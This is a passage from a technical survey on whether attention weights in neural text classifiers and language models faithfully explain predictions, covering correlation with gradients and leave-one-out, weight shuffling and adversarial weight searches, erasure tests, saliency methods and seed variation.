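$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t} = \alpha_t \, \sigma'(z) \; \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

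The word's importance is its attention weight multiplied by a factor for how strongly its vector pushes the prediction. That factor keeps tau below 1, but the weight is always part of the product. In a BiLSTM, word $t$ can affect every hidden state, and the gradient becomes a sum:

$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t} = \sigma'(z) \sum_s \alpha_s \; \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

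Here a word's own weight affects only one of the many terms that make up its importance. Suppose a text has two words with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and both hidden states respond to the first word with strength 0.2 and to the second with strength 0.8. The importance of the first word is then proportional to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2, and that of the second to 0.8, so the second word is four times as important even though it has one ninth of the weight.

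The derivation also shows that the averaging encoder's high scores are partly built into the measurement, since the gradient contains the attention weight as a factor. Leave-one-out has a similar property. If deleting word $t$ leaves the other vectors and their scores unchanged, the remaining weights grow in proportion to fill the gap, and the weighted sum $h_\alpha$ moves by

$$\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(h_\alpha - h_t)$$

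which again grows with the word's weight. So the averaging encoder shows what happens when weights and words correspond one to one, and the BiLSTM's lower scores show how far mixing can loosen that correspondence. They are not evidence that the weights misdescribe how the attention layer combines its inputs. Nor does the algebra explain why 20 Newsgroups came out so much lower than IMDb with the same kind of encoder.

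### Asking about hidden states instead of words

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) tested whether the hidden states with the largest attention weights also carry the most information about the network's output. They used most of Jain and Wallace's datasets and measured mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

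For each text, they ranked the hidden states by attention weight, then pooled the states of each rank across all texts. To estimate mutual information, they sorted these states into 50 to 200 clusters and compared the cluster labels with the outputs. Finally, they computed a version of Kendall's tau that counts disagreements near the top more heavily.

Across encoders and datasets, the average tau was 0.80 for additive attention and 0.45 for dot-product attention. A BiLSTM with additive attention, the combination at the centre of the 2019 dispute, averaged 0.92. The correlation tended to be lower where the attention weights were nearly equal, so Wen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from small differences between weights.

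Some correlation is expected, because a state with a larger weight contributes more to the output. To test whether the attention layer had learned anything more, Wen and colleagues froze the attention weights and trained the rest of the network. Tau fell by 0.71 on SST and 1.23 on the diabetes summaries, but by only 0.16 on IMDb and 0.07 on SNLI. When they froze the hidden states and trained the attention layer from scratch, tau stayed the same or rose slightly. On most of the datasets, then, the attention layer had learned to find informative states, and the encoder had not simply moved information to positions with large weights.

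These figures are compatible with Jain and Wallace's. Tau here compares averages over a whole dataset, so a value of 0.92 is weak evidence about any single review. It also concerns hidden states, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation in terms of input words would still need the missing link from words to states.

### How much a low correlation proves

Kendall's tau gives every pair of words equal weight, but most words in a long review have little effect on the prediction. Suppose that only ten of 179 words matter, and that attention and gradients both rank those ten first, in the same order, but rank the other 169 at random. Of the 15,931 pairs, 14,196 consist of two irrelevant words, so tau is only about 0.11. A tau of 0.37 could therefore reflect either full agreement or serious disagreement about the words that matter.

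Jain and Wallace acknowledge this problem and offer two replies. First, if irrelevant words were the cause, they should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. But the average tau between those two measures was over 0.2 higher than that between attention and leave-one-out, with SNLI the one exception, and about 0.25 higher than that between attention and gradients. Second, the tau between attention and leave-one-out was about 0.375 higher with the averaging encoder than with the BiLSTM, although the texts contained just as many irrelevant words.

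The replies make it unlikely that noise is the whole explanation, but they don't show how much noise there is. Gradients and leave-one-out both measure effects on the output, so they may rank even words with tiny effects similarly, in which case the order of those words is not noise for these two measures. In the averaging encoder, small weights go with small effects for the algebraic reason given above. Jain and Wallace leave open the possibility that attention agrees well with the other measures on the few most important words. Testing this would require deciding how many words to compare and how to compare two lists that may not contain the same words.

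The other weakness of the comparison is that neither gradients nor deletions reveal the true importance of a word. If a review calls a film "awful" twice, deleting either word may barely change the prediction, and leave-one-out will then rate both as unimportant. Jain and Wallace say that they do not regard these measures as ground truth, and that how strong a correlation ought to be is subjective. They base their argument on attention's poor agreement with more than one reasonable measure. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who challenged other parts of the paper, found this part convincing.

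### The case for using saliency methods instead

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue that if gradients are good enough to judge attention by, one might as well use the gradients. They observe that papers on attention as explanation often don't state what the explanation is for or who will use it. They find that the purpose is usually to learn which input words mattered most for a prediction, and the user is usually a model developer, who needs a faithful explanation more than a convincing one. Saliency methods, which score each input by its effect on a particular output, are designed for this purpose.

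Their main argument is that a saliency method typically follows the whole computation from the word embeddings (the vectors that represent the words at the start) to the output. Attention weights describe only one point along the way, where each vector may already combine information from several words. Attention also has little advantage in convenience, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network.

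Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity from saliency. The plain gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the input changed. Multiplying the gradient by the input estimates saliency, which is how much the input contributed to the output. If a model computes 5a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 2, the gradients are 5 and 1, but the contributions are 0.5 and 2. The model is more sensitive to a even though b accounts for most of the output.

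Gradients also fail when the output has levelled off. Suppose that a single input rises from 0 to 5 and takes a probability from 0.5 to 0.993. At 5 the curve is almost flat, so gradient times input gives only 0.03. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient over $m$ steps on the way from a neutral baseline $b$, such as a vector of zeros, to the actual input $x$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\right) \cdot (x_i - b_i)$$

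With enough steps, this gives about 0.49 in the example, which is the full rise in probability. The result depends on the baseline, which the user has to choose.

Bastings and Filippova cite a 2019 study by Ding and colleagues in which saliency methods produced better word alignments than attention, even in translation, where attention maps first became popular. They also acknowledge that saliency methods have weaknesses. Deleting words produces texts unlike any the model saw in training, so its confidence may drop because the text is odd, not because an important word is missing. Some saliency methods give unreliable results, and a list of scores for single words cannot fully explain a network in which words interact. Bastings and Filippova do not recommend a particular method, so developers must choose among several that can disagree.

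Their argument is strong for the purpose and user they specify. They accept that attention may help other users with other aims and that its role inside a network is worth studying for its own sake.

### Whether a word counts for or against the prediction

Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show that a word lowers the probability of the predicted class. In a restaurant review that praises the "good service" but calls the food "horrible garbage", both phrases may receive large weights, although only one supports the label "negative". Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often scores mislead in this way. They removed or masked the input element whose score had the largest absolute value and checked whether the model's confidence in its prediction changed in the direction that the score's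 sign implied. If removing or masking an element with a large positive score raised the model's confidence, they counted a violation.

They tested nine explanation methods on six tasks. The table gives the average share of violations for three of the methods and for random scores.

| Scores | Recurrent, convolutional and other non-transformer models | Transformers for questions about images |
|---|---|---|
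| Random | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Gradient times input | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |

In the older models, the results favour Bastings and Filippova's recommendation. In the transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, raw attention was hardly better than chance, but gradient times input was worse than chance and integrated gradients only a little better. On three of the four other measures that Liu and colleagues used, raw attention did better than integrated gradients in the transformers. The two columns differ in task as well as architecture, since Liu and colleagues tested these transformers only on questions about images. Depth seems to be one cause, since violations rose for almost all methods when they added layers to the non-transformer models in a separate experiment.

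Attention weights have no sign, so they can't show whether a word counts for or against a prediction. The test is still fair, because people who look at a heat map usually take a dark word as a reason for the prediction, and the test measures how often that reading is wrong. The missing sign is only part of the problem. When Liu and colleagues multiplied attention weights by the size of their gradients, ignoring the gradients' signs, violations on AG News fell from 28% to 7%. All the scores remained positive, so the improvement must have come from picking a different word.

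### Rankings in large language models

In models that generate text, how well attention measures feature importance depends more on the user's choice of heads and layers, because there are many to choose from. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compared attention in the last layer with gradient and deletion methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were sentiment classification, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and free text generation.

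They first had to correct an established test, which blanks out tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their importance scores, and measures how far the model's output shifts. Tokens with high scores tend to be kept in the sufficiency version of the test and removed in the comprehensiveness version. A method that gives many tokens high scores therefore keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test. On IMDb with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average while attention kept only 17, and random scores did more than twice as well (0.132 against 0.052).

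Huang and Chan corrected this by raising each method's scores to a power $a$, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{a} = \pi$$

They then averaged the results over values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95. On the two smaller models, attention came fourth and sixth out of nine for sufficiency, and fourth and seventh for comprehensiveness. On the 70-billion-parameter model, it came first out of eight for sufficiency, with 0.619 against 0.510 for random scores, and second for comprehensiveness, behind Huang and Chan's own method. That method combines attention with gradients, and it had an advantage because they tuned its number of layers for each dataset and model.

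These ranks are fragile. Attention came seventh, below random scores, only because of BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions where the values are several times larger than on the other datasets and dominate the average. Without BoolQ, attention would have come second. The differences between methods are also small, and most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the tokens.

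The kind of task seems to matter more than the overall rank. In another test, Huang and Chan deleted tokens in order of score, highest first, and recorded how readily the predicted label changed. With Mistral on IMDb, attention did best, at 0.272 against 0.189 for random scores. With Llama-3.1-8B on BoolQ, attention reached 0.239, barely above random scores at 0.229, while DeepLIFT, a method related to gradients, reached 0.296. A single sentiment word can often decide a label, whereas a yes-or-no question requires the model to relate the question to the passage over many layers. That may be why the last layer's weights are less informative on BoolQ, though Huang and Chan did not test this explanation.

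Huang and Chan also repeated the main test with the attention maps frozen, much as Jain and Wallace had held attention fixed when they took gradients. Several methods then did consistently better than raw attention, so Huang and Chan conclude that some tokens with large weights have little effect on the output. Speed remains a weak argument for attention. With Llama-3.1-8B, scoring a film review took 0.31 seconds with attention and 0.63 with gradient times input, although integrated gradients took 6.45 seconds and a method that blanks tokens one at a time took 45.

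None of these tests has a known correct explanation to compare against. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by constructing cases in which the model's answer shows whether it came from the passage or from training. For example, one passage claims that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the passage, while one that answers "Newport" relied on what it learned in training. If an explanation is good, an observer should be able to use the scores of the most highlighted words in the passage to tell which of these happened.

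Sun and colleagues ran this test on five open models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Blanking out tokens one at a time typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty about the source. The standard attention map, taken from the weights of an influential head in the last layer, removed only about 9%. Integrated gradients, one of the main methods recommended as a replacement for attention maps, also removed only about 9%.

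Attention weights from another head did much better. Sun and colleagues searched all layers for the head that most favoured the model's answer over the rival answer, and used that head's weights as the explanation. These weights removed about 16.5% of the uncertainty about the source. When the model had two passages to choose from, they removed about 25% of the uncertainty about which one it had used, compared with 18% for blanking out tokens. How well attention works as an attribution method therefore depends heavily on which head is used. The search requires knowing the rival answer in advance, which the experiment supplied but a user often won't have.

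Every method became less accurate as the passages grew longer. With two long passages, the attention-based methods favoured the earlier one, while integrated gradients and blanking out tokens favoured the later one. Sun and colleagues saw the same biases after swapping the passages.

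## Changing or erasing the weights of a trained classifier

Correlations can show that attention weights disagree with other measures of importance, but testing whether the weights affect the output requires changing them. Jain and Wallace did this in the second half of their case against attention as explanation. They replaced a trained network's attention weights for a given text and left the hidden states and output layer unchanged. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, different weights should produce a different prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the new heat map is as plausible an explanation as the old one.

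### Measuring the change

For changes in the output, Jain and Wallace again used the total variation distance (TVD), half the summed absolute difference between the old and new output probabilities. With two classes, this is simply how far the probability of either class moves. For changes in the weights they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each set of weights with the average of the two:

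$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \beta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \alpha_j \ln\frac{\alpha_j}{m_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \beta_j \ln\frac{\beta_j}{m_j}, \qquad m_j = \frac{\alpha_j + \beta_j}{2}$$

JSD is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical. It reaches its maximum of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, when no position has weight in both sets. This maximum is the same for texts of any length. If two words have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and swap them, the JSD is 0.37.

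### Shuffling the weights

In the simpler of their two tests, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights among its positions 100 times, recomputed the output each time and recorded the median TVD from the original output. Shuffling doesn't change the weights' values, so a text with one dominant weight still has one, but on a random word.

Their main example is a negative film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive and put a large attention weight on "waste". Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006, so in half of the shuffles the probability stayed between about 0.004 and 0.016, and the network still clearly classified the review as negative.

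The same was true of many texts in the other collections, including texts in which one word had most of the weight. A heat map looks most informative for such texts because it seems to single out the reason for the prediction.

Hospital summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception. When the network had predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the output a great deal. Jain and Wallace again point to the few words that strongly indicate the disease, and suspect that the prediction changes when those words lose their weight. The summaries are so long that a random shuffle nearly always moves the weight to other words. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that, in Jain and Wallace's results, shuffling also had a considerable effect on questions about CNN news articles, where the network has to pick one name out of an article instead of choosing between two labels.

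### Searching for the most different weights

Shuffling shows what happens with typical alternatives. Jain and Wallace also looked for the most extreme one, by having an optimiser solve this problem for each text:

$$\text{maximise } \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \hat{\alpha}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}), \hat{y}(\hat{\alpha})\big) \leq \epsilon$$

Here $\hat{\alpha}$ are the original weights, $\tilde{\alpha}$ the new ones, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in output that still counts as no change. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.01 for classification and to 0.05 for question answering, where small changes across many possible answers can add up. They searched for several alternatives at once, using an objective that favoured weights that differed from one another as well as from the originals. They heavily penalised alternatives that changed the output by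 more than $\epsilon$, and counted only those within the limit in the final result. They called the resulting weights adversarial.

For many texts, the optimiser found weights with a JSD close to the maximum. In the film review it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the probability was again 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction. They also expected weights concentrated on one word to be harder to replace than evenly spread ones, but they were only slightly harder.

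The results on the diabetes data were again closer to what one would hope. For patients whom the network judged diabetic, the optimiser could not move the weights far without changing the output, but for the others it could. This difference makes sense if the network predicts "no diabetes" when it finds no sign of the disease, since then no particular position in the text matters.

The JSD between two attention maps can be high even when they give the same explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that in Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples, the adversarial weights fall on another occurrence of the right word. One example asks where Sandra is, given the text "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden". Moving all the weight from one "garden" to the other gives the maximum JSD, but both maps indicate the answer "garden".

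### Why such weights are easy to find

The output layer of a binary classifier adds everything up into one number, the logit, and converts it to a probability. Leaving aside a constant, the logit can be written as an average of what each hidden state would have produced alone:

$$z = \sum_s \alpha_s z_s, \qquad z_s = \theta \cdot h_s$$

Suppose three hidden states give logits of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1. Any weighted average of these lies between 3.9 and 4.1, so the probability lies between 0.980 and 0.984. The optimiser could put all the weight on any one of the three words and stay well within the limit of 0.01.

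Now suppose the hidden states push the logit to 4, −1 and −1, with weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The logit is 3.5 and the probability 0.97. Swapping the first two weights lowers the logit to −0.75 and the probability to 0.32. The positive diabetes cases seem to follow this pattern. The same attention layer can therefore affect the prediction strongly for one text and hardly at all for another, depending on how much the hidden states differ.

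Even when words contribute differently to the logit, the attention weights of a long text can be changed in many ways without changing the prediction. The 179 weights of a typical film review must add up to 1, and keeping the logit exactly the same adds only one more condition. This leaves 177 independent ways to adjust the weights, as long as none becomes negative. Wiegreffe and Pinter make this point in general terms, so they are not surprised that the search for alternative weights succeeded. In a review praising "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", such a search moved all the weight to one arbitrary word, and the probability of "positive" stayed above 0.998.

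The search is even easier when the classifier is confident. Logits of 5 and 8 are far apart, but the corresponding probabilities, 0.993 and 0.9997, differ by less than 0.01. Part of the classifier's apparent insensitivity to the weights therefore comes from measuring the change in probabilities rather than in logits.

There is some evidence that the hidden states of recurrent networks are alike. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) measures their conicity, the average cosine of the angle between each vector and the mean of all of them, which is 1 if they all point the same way. Conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 for LSTM encoders on various tasks. It was much lower for random vectors, with angles of about 89 degrees on the two hospital datasets. The paper concludes that this similarity is one potential reason why shuffled weights give nearly the same result. It can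 hardly be the only reason, because a cosine of 0.43 still corresponds to an angle of about 65 degrees.

The effect of changing the weights also depends on the task. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) describes experiments with equal, random and shuffled weights. These changes had little effect on the classification of single texts, as Jain and Wallace had found, but performance fell much further in tasks that involve pairs of texts or text generation. The proposed explanation is that attention in a single-text classifier works only as a gate that lets more or less of each hidden state through, because the classifier uses the same learned query for every text. In translation, the query changes with each output word, and the network needs different source words each time. Most of the evidence in the 2019 dispute therefore comes from single-text classification, where attention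 matters least.

### Weights that the network did not choose

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that Jain and Wallace asked an important question, but deny that altering the weights answers it. Their main technical objection is that the experiments detach the weights from the part of the network that computes them. A network learns its scoring function together with its other layers, and each comes to depend on the others. Jain and Wallace treated every weight as a free number and chose new ones separately for each text. They did not show that any network, with one set of learned parameters, would produce these weights across a whole dataset. They also did not report how much attention weights vary between two ordinary training runs, so a reader cannot tell how unusual a given JSD is.

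The other complaint is that the original weights may still explain the prediction even if another set would have led to the same one. For example, a review can contain several phrases that would each justify the label "negative", and an attention map that highlights one of them is not false just because it leaves out the rest.

Jain and Wallace had already conceded part of this in a revised version of their paper, after an online exchange between the two sides. They wrote that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the attention layer, and that a prediction may have more than one plausible explanation. They thought the model should then highlight all of them, but accepted that others may be content with a sufficient but incomplete explanation. They also said their experiments measured only how far one particular heat map determines the output.

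The complaint about detached weights is a valid objection to the claim that the adversarial maps are equally good explanations. The network put its weight on "waste", so a map that highlights "was" describes a calculation the network never performed.

It is less convincing as an objection to changing the weights at all. Testing whether a component affects the output usually means giving it a value it would not have taken by itself. The altered sum is also still an average of the same hidden states, so the output layer does not receive an entirely new kind of input. If 100 shuffles of the weights barely change a prediction, the original weights made little difference to it, whether or not the network could have produced any others. One cannot then conclude from the heat map that the network classified the review as negative *because* it attended to "waste".

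Researchers still disagree about how far an explanation must rule out alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter grant that under a strict definition, where an explanation must state what is responsible for the output, it is reasonable to ask for a single answer, and they see value in testing alternatives. Jain and Wiegreffe (2023), who came from opposite sides of the debate, revisited it in the joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* Jain's side had agreed that several valid causes can exist, but asked whether attention shows which of them the model used. It had also agreed that the proper object of study is the whole attention mechanism and not a single heat map, but asked why researchers still print heat maps for a handful of examples in their papers. Both speakers now accepted that the answer depends on the dataset and the model. In 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter had responded by proposing four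 tests, all of which involve training further networks.

### Erasing one weight at a time

Working independently of Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested in *Is Attention Interpretable?* whether attention weights identify the important hidden states. This test is less demanding than asking whether the weights identify the important words, because a network could pass it even if its encoder had mixed the words beyond recognition.

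To measure the importance of a hidden state, they set its weight to 0 and rescaled the others to add up to 1 again. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, erasing the first leaves 0.73 and 0.27. Without rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred during the output layer's training. With rescaling, erasing a weight changes the weighted sum just as deleting a word does under the averaging encoder, so a large weight makes a large difference only if the erased state is unlike the weighted sum of all the states.

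Serrano and Smith trained networks to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and to predict the star ratings of reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp, with five or ten possible ratings. Some networks applied attention to all the words of a text at once. Others were hierarchical, with one attention layer to combine words into sentences and another to combine sentences into a document. In the hierarchical networks, they tested only the sentence weights.

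They first compared erasing the largest weight with erasing one chosen at random. Erasing the largest weight nearly always shifted the output distribution more. In the exceptions, the two weights tended to be close in size, as one would expect if the weights reflect importance. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4.

The results look weaker when measured by changes in the predicted class. In the hierarchical recurrent networks, neither erasing the top weight nor erasing a random one changed the decision in 84.2% to 89.6% of cases, depending on the dataset. In 7.6% to 12.2%, erasing the top weight changed the decision but erasing the random one did not. The reverse happened in less than 3%. Erasing the top weight was thus several times as likely to change the decision as erasing a random one, but it usually did not. Serrano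 and Smith found this surprising, because attention in these networks typically covered ten sentences or fewer.

### Erasing weights until the decision changes

A heat map may correctly highlight a group of hidden states even if no single one is decisive. Serrano and Smith therefore erased weights one after another, from the largest down, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should put the states that support the decision near the top, so few erasures should be needed. They could not try every subset to find the smallest one that changed the class, so they compared the attention ranking with three others.

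One was random. Another used the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight, which indicates how much that probability would rise if the weight increased slightly. The last multiplied this gradient by the weight.

Ranking by attention often did better than the random order but in many cases fell well short of the gradient rankings. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, ranking by gradient gave a smaller set than ranking by attention for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient gave the smaller set on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention did. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight usually improved the ranking slightly more.

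Attention did relatively well at finding a single decisive item. Of the 24 models, with and without an encoder, 14 changed their decision more often when only attention's top-ranked item was erased than when only the gradient's was. The gradient's advantage therefore came from texts that required several erasures.

Part of that advantage follows from how the test works. A hidden state can receive a large weight but count against the predicted class, in which case erasing it makes the decision firmer. Attention weights have no sign, so they cannot distinguish such states from those that support the decision, but the gradient can. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that a state could also be called important if it pushes strongly towards any class. Attention might do better under that broader definition, but they had no good way to test it. They also do not treat the gradient as the correct answer,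 since a smaller set shows only that the set chosen by attention was not the smallest.

The results again depended heavily on the encoder. With recurrent encoders, which spread information across the whole text, many attention weights could be erased before the decision changed. When Serrano and Smith used convolutional encoders instead, which mix each word only with its close neighbours, decisions changed after far fewer erasures. With no encoder, they changed after even fewer, and attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This is consistent with Jain and Wallace's finding that attention matches feature importance most closely when the vector at each position does not include information from the rest of the text.

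### When a text repeats its evidence

Repetition in the input complicates all these tests, as it does leave-one-out. A question about sport may mention the subject in several sentences, any of which would be enough to classify it. Suppose that five sentences would each give a logit of 4 for "sport" on their own, and that the first has a weight of 0.6 while the others have 0.1 each. Shuffling the weights doesn't change the logit, and neither does erasing the first sentence, because the other four still give a logit of 4. Yet the first sentence supplied 2.4 of the original 4, more than the others combined.

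The heat map is wrong if calling a sentence important means that the decision would have been different without it, since no single sentence meets that condition. The map is right if an important sentence is just one that contributed much to the sum. Shuffling and erasure tests measure importance in the first, stricter sense, so a null result may reflect the text more than the attention layer.

A recurrent encoder can create repetition that isn't in the text by copying information about "waste" into the hidden states of neighbouring words. Erasing the weight at "waste" then removes only one of the copies. Serrano and Smith suspect that this partly explains their own results and those of Jain and Wallace.

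Erasing whole sets handles repetition better because it can remove all the copies. Even a perfect ranking may require many erasures, however, so a late change of decision is not by itself evidence against attention. The comparison with the gradient is more informative, since both rankings are tested on the same text. In networks that attend to hundreds of words, however, Serrano and Smith often had to erase far into the small weights before the decision changed, and a list that long is still of little use to a reader even if it is correct.

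### Erasure as a check on newer attention explanations

A complementary test keeps only the highlighted parts and checks whether the model still makes the same prediction. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, used both tests to evaluate explanations from a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case. The model converts each sentence of the case into a vector and computes separate attention weights for each law, using the law's text as the source of the query. Each of three heads contributes its top sentence, so an explanation has one to three distinct sentences. For the Indian law on cruelty by a husband or his relatives, one selected sentence described a man harassing his wife for a larger dowry.

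The model processes each sentence separately before the attention layer, so each weight corresponds to a single sentence. This avoids the mixing that was a problem in the recurrent networks. Deleting a sentence from the case has the same effect as setting its weights to 0 and rescaling the rest.

| Cases | Laws to choose from | Prediction disappears without the highlighted sentences | Prediction remains with only those sentences |
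|---|---|---|---|
| Indian courts | 100 | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| European Court of Human Rights | 10 | 12.2% | 90.2% |

For the European cases, the highlighted sentences were nearly always enough for the prediction but seldom necessary. Pawar and colleagues suggest that this is because these case descriptions are longer and more repetitive. Length probably matters little, since they average 72 sentences and the Indian ones 57, but repetition would produce this pattern. So would a model that predicts common articles on slight evidence, which is easier when there are only ten to choose from. To distinguish these explanations, one would have to repeat both tests with randomly chosen sentences, which Pawar and colleagues don't report doing. Their figures support the claim that the highlighted sentences usually contain enough for the prediction, but they don't show that choosing sentences by attention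 weight works better than choosing them at random.

Erasure has since been applied to other kinds of model. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, use it to support interpreting the attention weights of a model that forecasts irregular measurements, such as a hospital patient's heart rate and laboratory values. The model adds the output of its attention layers to the last observed value, so erasing weights can test only this adjustment, not the whole forecast. For language models, *Contribution Weights* (2026) describes a version that sets the value vectors of chosen tokens to zero in every layer. On a set of school mathematics problems, raw attention weights predicted the damage from this erasure less reliably than a measure that also accounts for the size and direction of the value vectors.

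## Training further models to test the weights

Overwriting a trained network's attention weights leaves it unclear whether any network would produce the new weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained further networks for each of their four tests. They used only BiLSTM classifiers and six of Jain and Wallace's binary classification datasets. One of these, Anemia, contains hospital summaries averaging 2,188 tokens, which the network must classify as describing chronic or acute anaemia.

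### Equal weights

If a network classifies just as well without learned attention, its attention weights are unlikely to explain its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested for this by training networks that gave every position the same weight. The table compares the F1 scores of these networks with those of networks with learned attention.

| Data | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
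| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the two news collections are unsuitable for testing whether attention explains predictions, and dropped them from the later tests. They kept SST as a borderline case. Dropping the news collections removes some of the evidence against attention as an explanation, since 20 Newsgroups had produced some of the lowest correlations between attention weights and feature importance.

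However, we can learn little about a network trained with attention from one that learned to manage without it. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) imposed equal weights on networks that had learned to use attention. On 20 Newsgroups, F1 fell by 9.8 points with additive attention and by 35.2 with dot-product attention. On AG News, it fell by only 2.3 points with either. There is therefore a stronger case for setting aside AG News than 20 Newsgroups, where the trained networks did depend on their weights.

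### Different random seeds

A seed determines the random numbers from which training starts. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in their seeds and measured how much the attention weights for the same text varied between them. This variation is the baseline that Jain and Wallace's search lacked.

The weights changed little from seed to seed on SST, but on Diabetes they varied widely for patients without the disease. This was the same group for whom Jain and Wallace's optimiser had easily found very different weights. This variation makes the optimiser's success with that group weaker evidence against attention.

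Seed variation is also a problem for anyone who uses the heat maps. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained ten copies of each of their recurrent and convolutional networks and compared the most highly weighted positions. On average, 40% to 60% of these positions differed between seeds. Two copies could both classify a review correctly, with high confidence, while attending to completely different words.

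Madhyastha and Jain found a similar pattern with gradients and with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs on altered versions of a text, so the problem is not specific to attention. Because the maps vary between networks, one network's map cannot be treated as a guide to how such networks in general solve the task. Each map could still be faithful to its own network, since two networks may have learned to rely on different words.

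To make training less sensitive to the random seed, Madhyastha and Jain kept a running average of the network's parameters over all training steps and, after each pass through the data, continued from that average. This reduced the variation in accuracy between seeds by 72% on average and made the attention weights more similar across seeds. Mean accuracy hardly changed on most datasets, although for the convolutional network on Diabetes it dropped from 87.4% to 85.9%. The method is useful for making training runs produce more similar networks, but it does not make any single attention map a better account of its network.

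### Weights as a guide for a simpler network

In their next test, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred the weights to a network that processes each word separately. They replaced the BiLSTM and the attention layer with a simple word-level layer, and combined its outputs using weights fixed in advance for each text, during both training and testing. If the network classified well, the weights must have been high for words that are informative by themselves.

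The table gives the F1 scores. The adversarial weights come from a network that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to copy the BiLSTM's predictions while attending to different positions.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-level network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
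| Adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the word-level network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. On IMDb it matched the BiLSTM's score of 0.902. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the weights are not arbitrary and contain some measure of word importance that holds beyond the network that produced them.

The adversarial weights were usually much worse guides, except on the Anemia dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter explain that most Anemia examples are positive and that positive cases tend to contain a few telling words, which makes the helpful weights hard to replace. The adversarial weights for this dataset were also closer to the original weights, with a JSD of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 for the other datasets.

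The Diabetes result is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the adversarial network that supplied the weights reached an F1 score of only 0.690. The IMDb result is better evidence because the adversarial network there scored 0.905, as good as the original, yet its weights were worse guides than equal weights.

That result also shows the limits of the test. The adversarial network classified film reviews well with weights that were useless to a word-level network, presumably because its BiLSTM had moved the relevant information to other positions. Its weights failed the test even though they accurately showed how it combined its hidden states. The test therefore measures whether weights pick out informative words, which they could do without revealing how the original network reached its prediction.

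The weights may also pass on some of the BiLSTM's inferences about the text, since it processes the whole text before assigning them. In a mixed review, it could give more weight to "dull" than to "charming" because it has already identified the review as negative. The word-level network would then benefit from information that it could not have obtained alone. The weights could still be a good guide to which words matter, but the experiment does not separate the two effects.

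### A network trained to attend elsewhere

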